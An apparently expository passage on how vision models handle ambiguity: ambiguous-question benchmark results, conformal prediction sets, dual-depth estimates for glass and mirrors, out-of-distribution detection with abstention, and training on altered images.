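"What colour is the car?" has no single answer if a photograph shows a red car and a blue one. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked five models questions like this about photographs from the standard COCO collection. They counted a response as correct if it covered the possibilities or asked which object the user meant. Without further instructions, the models gave a single answer in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

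The researchers then tried three changes. In the first, they asked the models to list the visible candidates before answering. In the second, they marked the candidates in the picture. In the third, they marked the candidates and also gave the models a fixed procedure, which was to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fitted the question, and then decide how to respond.

| Correct responses to ambiguous questions | No help | List candidates | Marks only | Marks and procedure |
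|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0% | 45.1% | 0.7% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.5% | 44.7% | 9.8% | 91.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.0% | 37.0% | 5.0% | 87.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% |

Four of the models often listed several candidates and then answered as if there were only one. The procedure helped these models, but marks alone made little difference. The list alone was enough for Gemini, which did better with the list (71%) than with the procedure (61%) on a second collection of photographs.

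The procedure didn't make the models ask needless questions. When only one object fitted, every model still gave a direct answer at least 99% of the time.

Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that models perceive the alternatives but fail to act on them. That seems right for the runs that listed several objects. But "the car" suggests that the user has one car in mind, and a person might reasonably answer about the nearest one. The procedure includes an instruction not to choose when there are several candidates, so some of the gain may come from clearer instructions. The experiment also didn't test the procedure without the marks.

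A general form of the procedure was less dependable elsewhere. It required models to find the relevant objects and relations, check those relations and commit only to what was visible. On 100 statements about spatial relations, Gemini's accuracy rose from 44% to 87%, but just asking for the evidence raised it to 86%. Mistral's accuracy fell from 73% to 70%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

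The researchers also asked models what stage an activity had reached, such as whether a tool had touched an object yet. The table gives averages for the five models.

| Subject | No procedure | General procedure | Procedure for the right distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical change | 26.7% | 38.3% | 80.0% |
| Assembly | 44.7% | 44.0% | 79.7% |
| Traffic | 52.7% | 48.3% | 74.3% |
| Use of objects | 37.0% | 32.7% | 59.7% |

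The last column isn't available in practice, because the researchers told the models which two stages to distinguish. Three models that had to choose the distinction themselves chose correctly only 35% to 62% of the time, and their accuracy was hardly better than with the general procedure. A procedure for the wrong distinction was worse than the general one.

Adding such a procedure to every question could lower accuracy on many of them. Gemini lost 31.7 points on traffic pictures with the general version. On pictures of drawing and craft, even the procedure for the right distinction lowered accuracy. Models scored 79.2% when given only the two possible stages and 42.9% when also given the procedure.

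### Answers that contain more than one label

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. For a rate of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Take n labelled pictures that the model didn't train on, and have the model assign probabilities to the possible answers.
2. Give each picture a score of 1 minus the probability of its correct answer, so that a high score means a bad surprise.
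3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. This is the cutoff.
4. For a new picture, report every answer whose probability is at least 1 minus the cutoff.

Suppose a team uses 99 blurry photographs of animals, and the 90th score is 0.93. The system then reports every answer with a probability of at least 7%. If it gives four legs 91% and five legs 9%, the user sees "four or five". If it gives four legs 99%, the user sees only "four".

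The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. This guarantee requires the new picture to come from the same source as the 99, so that any of the 100 was equally likely to be the new one. The 90% is an average over pictures and over possible choices of the 99.

A system can meet that average while failing on every unusual input. When five-legged dogs are rare, a system that reports only "four" for every dog meets the 90% target but misses every five-legged one. If the inputs then shift so that half the dogs have five legs, the same sets contain the correct count only half the time, and the guarantee no longer applies.

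A team could calculate a separate cutoff for unusual animals, but it would need labelled examples of them (at least nine for a 90% target). It would also have to choose which cutoff to use for each new picture, which is hard if the system hasn't detected anything unusual. Using the stricter cutoff for every animal avoids that choice, but if the model gives the correct count a tiny probability, the sets must include so many numbers that the user learns little from them.

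### Two distances for one pixel

Glass and mirrors create a similar problem for systems that estimate distance. Suppose a robot is two metres from a glass door and six metres from the wall behind it. Light from both reaches the same pixel, so both distances are correct, but an ordinary depth map stores only one distance per pixel.

Training can make the single answer worse than either. Suppose half the training labels for such pixels give the glass and half give the wall, and the training objective is the average squared error:

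½ × (d − 2)² + ½ × (d − 6)²

The error is smallest at d = 4 metres, where there is nothing. A network with two outputs can avoid this if training corrects only the output closer to the label. One output can then settle at 2 metres and the other at 6 metres. The robot should use the nearer distance to avoid a collision, and can use the farther one to map the room beyond.

With a mirror, the second distance is to something that isn't there. If the mirror is two metres away and reflects a chair three metres in front of it, the chair appears to be five metres away, behind the mirror. The robot should stop at the mirror, but it needs the five-metre estimate to avoid adding a chair to its map of the next room.

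The drawback is that each pixel needs two distances and an estimate of how likely each is. On an ordinary wall, the second distance output may receive little training and produce a false surface. A robot that always stops for the nearest estimate would halt in front of empty space. Training data are also harder to collect, since the labels must sometimes include the glass and sometimes what lies behind it.

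### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and asking for help

A system can't list an alternative that it has no label for, but it may be able to detect that an input is unfamiliar. An *out-of-distribution detector* gives each input a score and flags those beyond a threshold. The score can be the model's highest probability, the distance between the input's activations and those of training pictures, or the overall level of the logits:

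level = ln(sum of exp(logit) over all labels)

The level is about −1.95 for the toaster, which received logits of −2 for "dog" and −5 for "cat", and about 12.05 for the real dog, which received logits of 12 and 9. Both pictures received a 95% probability of "dog", but a threshold of 5 on the level would separate them. The separation won't always be this clear, because standard training lets the level drift.

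When odd inputs are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of odd inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, and one input in 1,000 is odd. Among 100,000 inputs, it will catch 95 of the 100 odd ones and raise 4,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 54 will be real. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the odd inputs.

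A five-legged dog is hard for such a detector to catch, because most of the picture shows an ordinary dog. Even a correct alarm indicates only that something is unusual, without pointing to the legs.

After an alarm, the system can *abstain*, meaning that it declines to give a single answer or passes the case to a person. The decision rule can include this option. If the alternative interpretation has a 9% probability, then under the costs used earlier, staying silent has an expected cost of 9 and raising an alarm has an expected cost of 0.91. If having a person check the picture costs 0.5 and the person is always right, asking has the lowest expected cost.

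If that person is wrong one time in ten, the expected cost of asking rises to about 1.49, and it's better to raise the alarm directly. In Austin, a Waymo car asked a remote agent about the school bus and got the wrong answer. Asking also takes time that a moving car may not have. A system that abstains too readily leaves people to do its work, but most of the vision-language models that Lan and colleagues tested had the opposite problem and almost never answered "unknown", even with no picture.

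### Training on altered pictures

Developers could instead train a model on pictures that contradict its expectations. Related experiments suggest that training can teach a model to use evidence it previously failed to use. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that training a model on 800 examples of a synthetic counting task raised its accuracy from 3.0% to 68.6%. The researchers left the vision encoder unchanged, and a probe of the encoder's output had already reached 65.0%. The improvement carried over only partly to related tasks.

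In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) also trained models to count, adjusting only the output layer. They report gains on synthetic images and smaller gains on real ones, with a slight loss on real images of six objects. Some of the models' earlier biases remained.

Training on pairs of images may discourage answers that ignore the image. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) tested eight models on pairs of natural images with two questions each, and gave credit only if a model answered all four correctly. Ordinary training on such pairs raised this score by 5.07 to 9.97 points. Training a model to prefer the right answer for each image over the wrong one added another 0.06 to 4.28 points.

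Moondream-2B and two Molmo models, which are built to point at what they count, averaged 36.02% on VLMBias, a test that uses altered pictures. That was about twice the average of the five leading models in the original test. But Vo and colleagues found that Moondream got none of the patterned grids right, though it counted most of the animals' legs correctly.

These experiments don't show whether a model trained on five-legged dogs would detect a second tail on a dog. Older results give some reason to doubt it. When Alcorn and colleagues trained a classifier on objects in strange poses, it improved little on other objects of the same kinds. A classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained to reject meaningless pictures also rejected many recognisable ones made by the same type of generator. To find out, a developer would need to exclude whole kinds of oddity from training, such as every change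 to tails, and test on those.

Training on unusual pictures can also reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues' network was 16 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs when they trained it only on repainted ones, but training it on both avoided this drop.

A training mixture can still give a model the wrong prior. If half the dogs in training have five legs, the model may learn that five-legged dogs are common and report far too many of them.

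A developer who knows that the true figure is one dog in 10,000 can correct for this by subtracting the logarithm of 9,999, about 9.2, from the difference between the logits for five and four legs. This restores the right prior and keeps what the model has learned about detecting legs, but it doesn't help with an oddity whose frequency is unknown.
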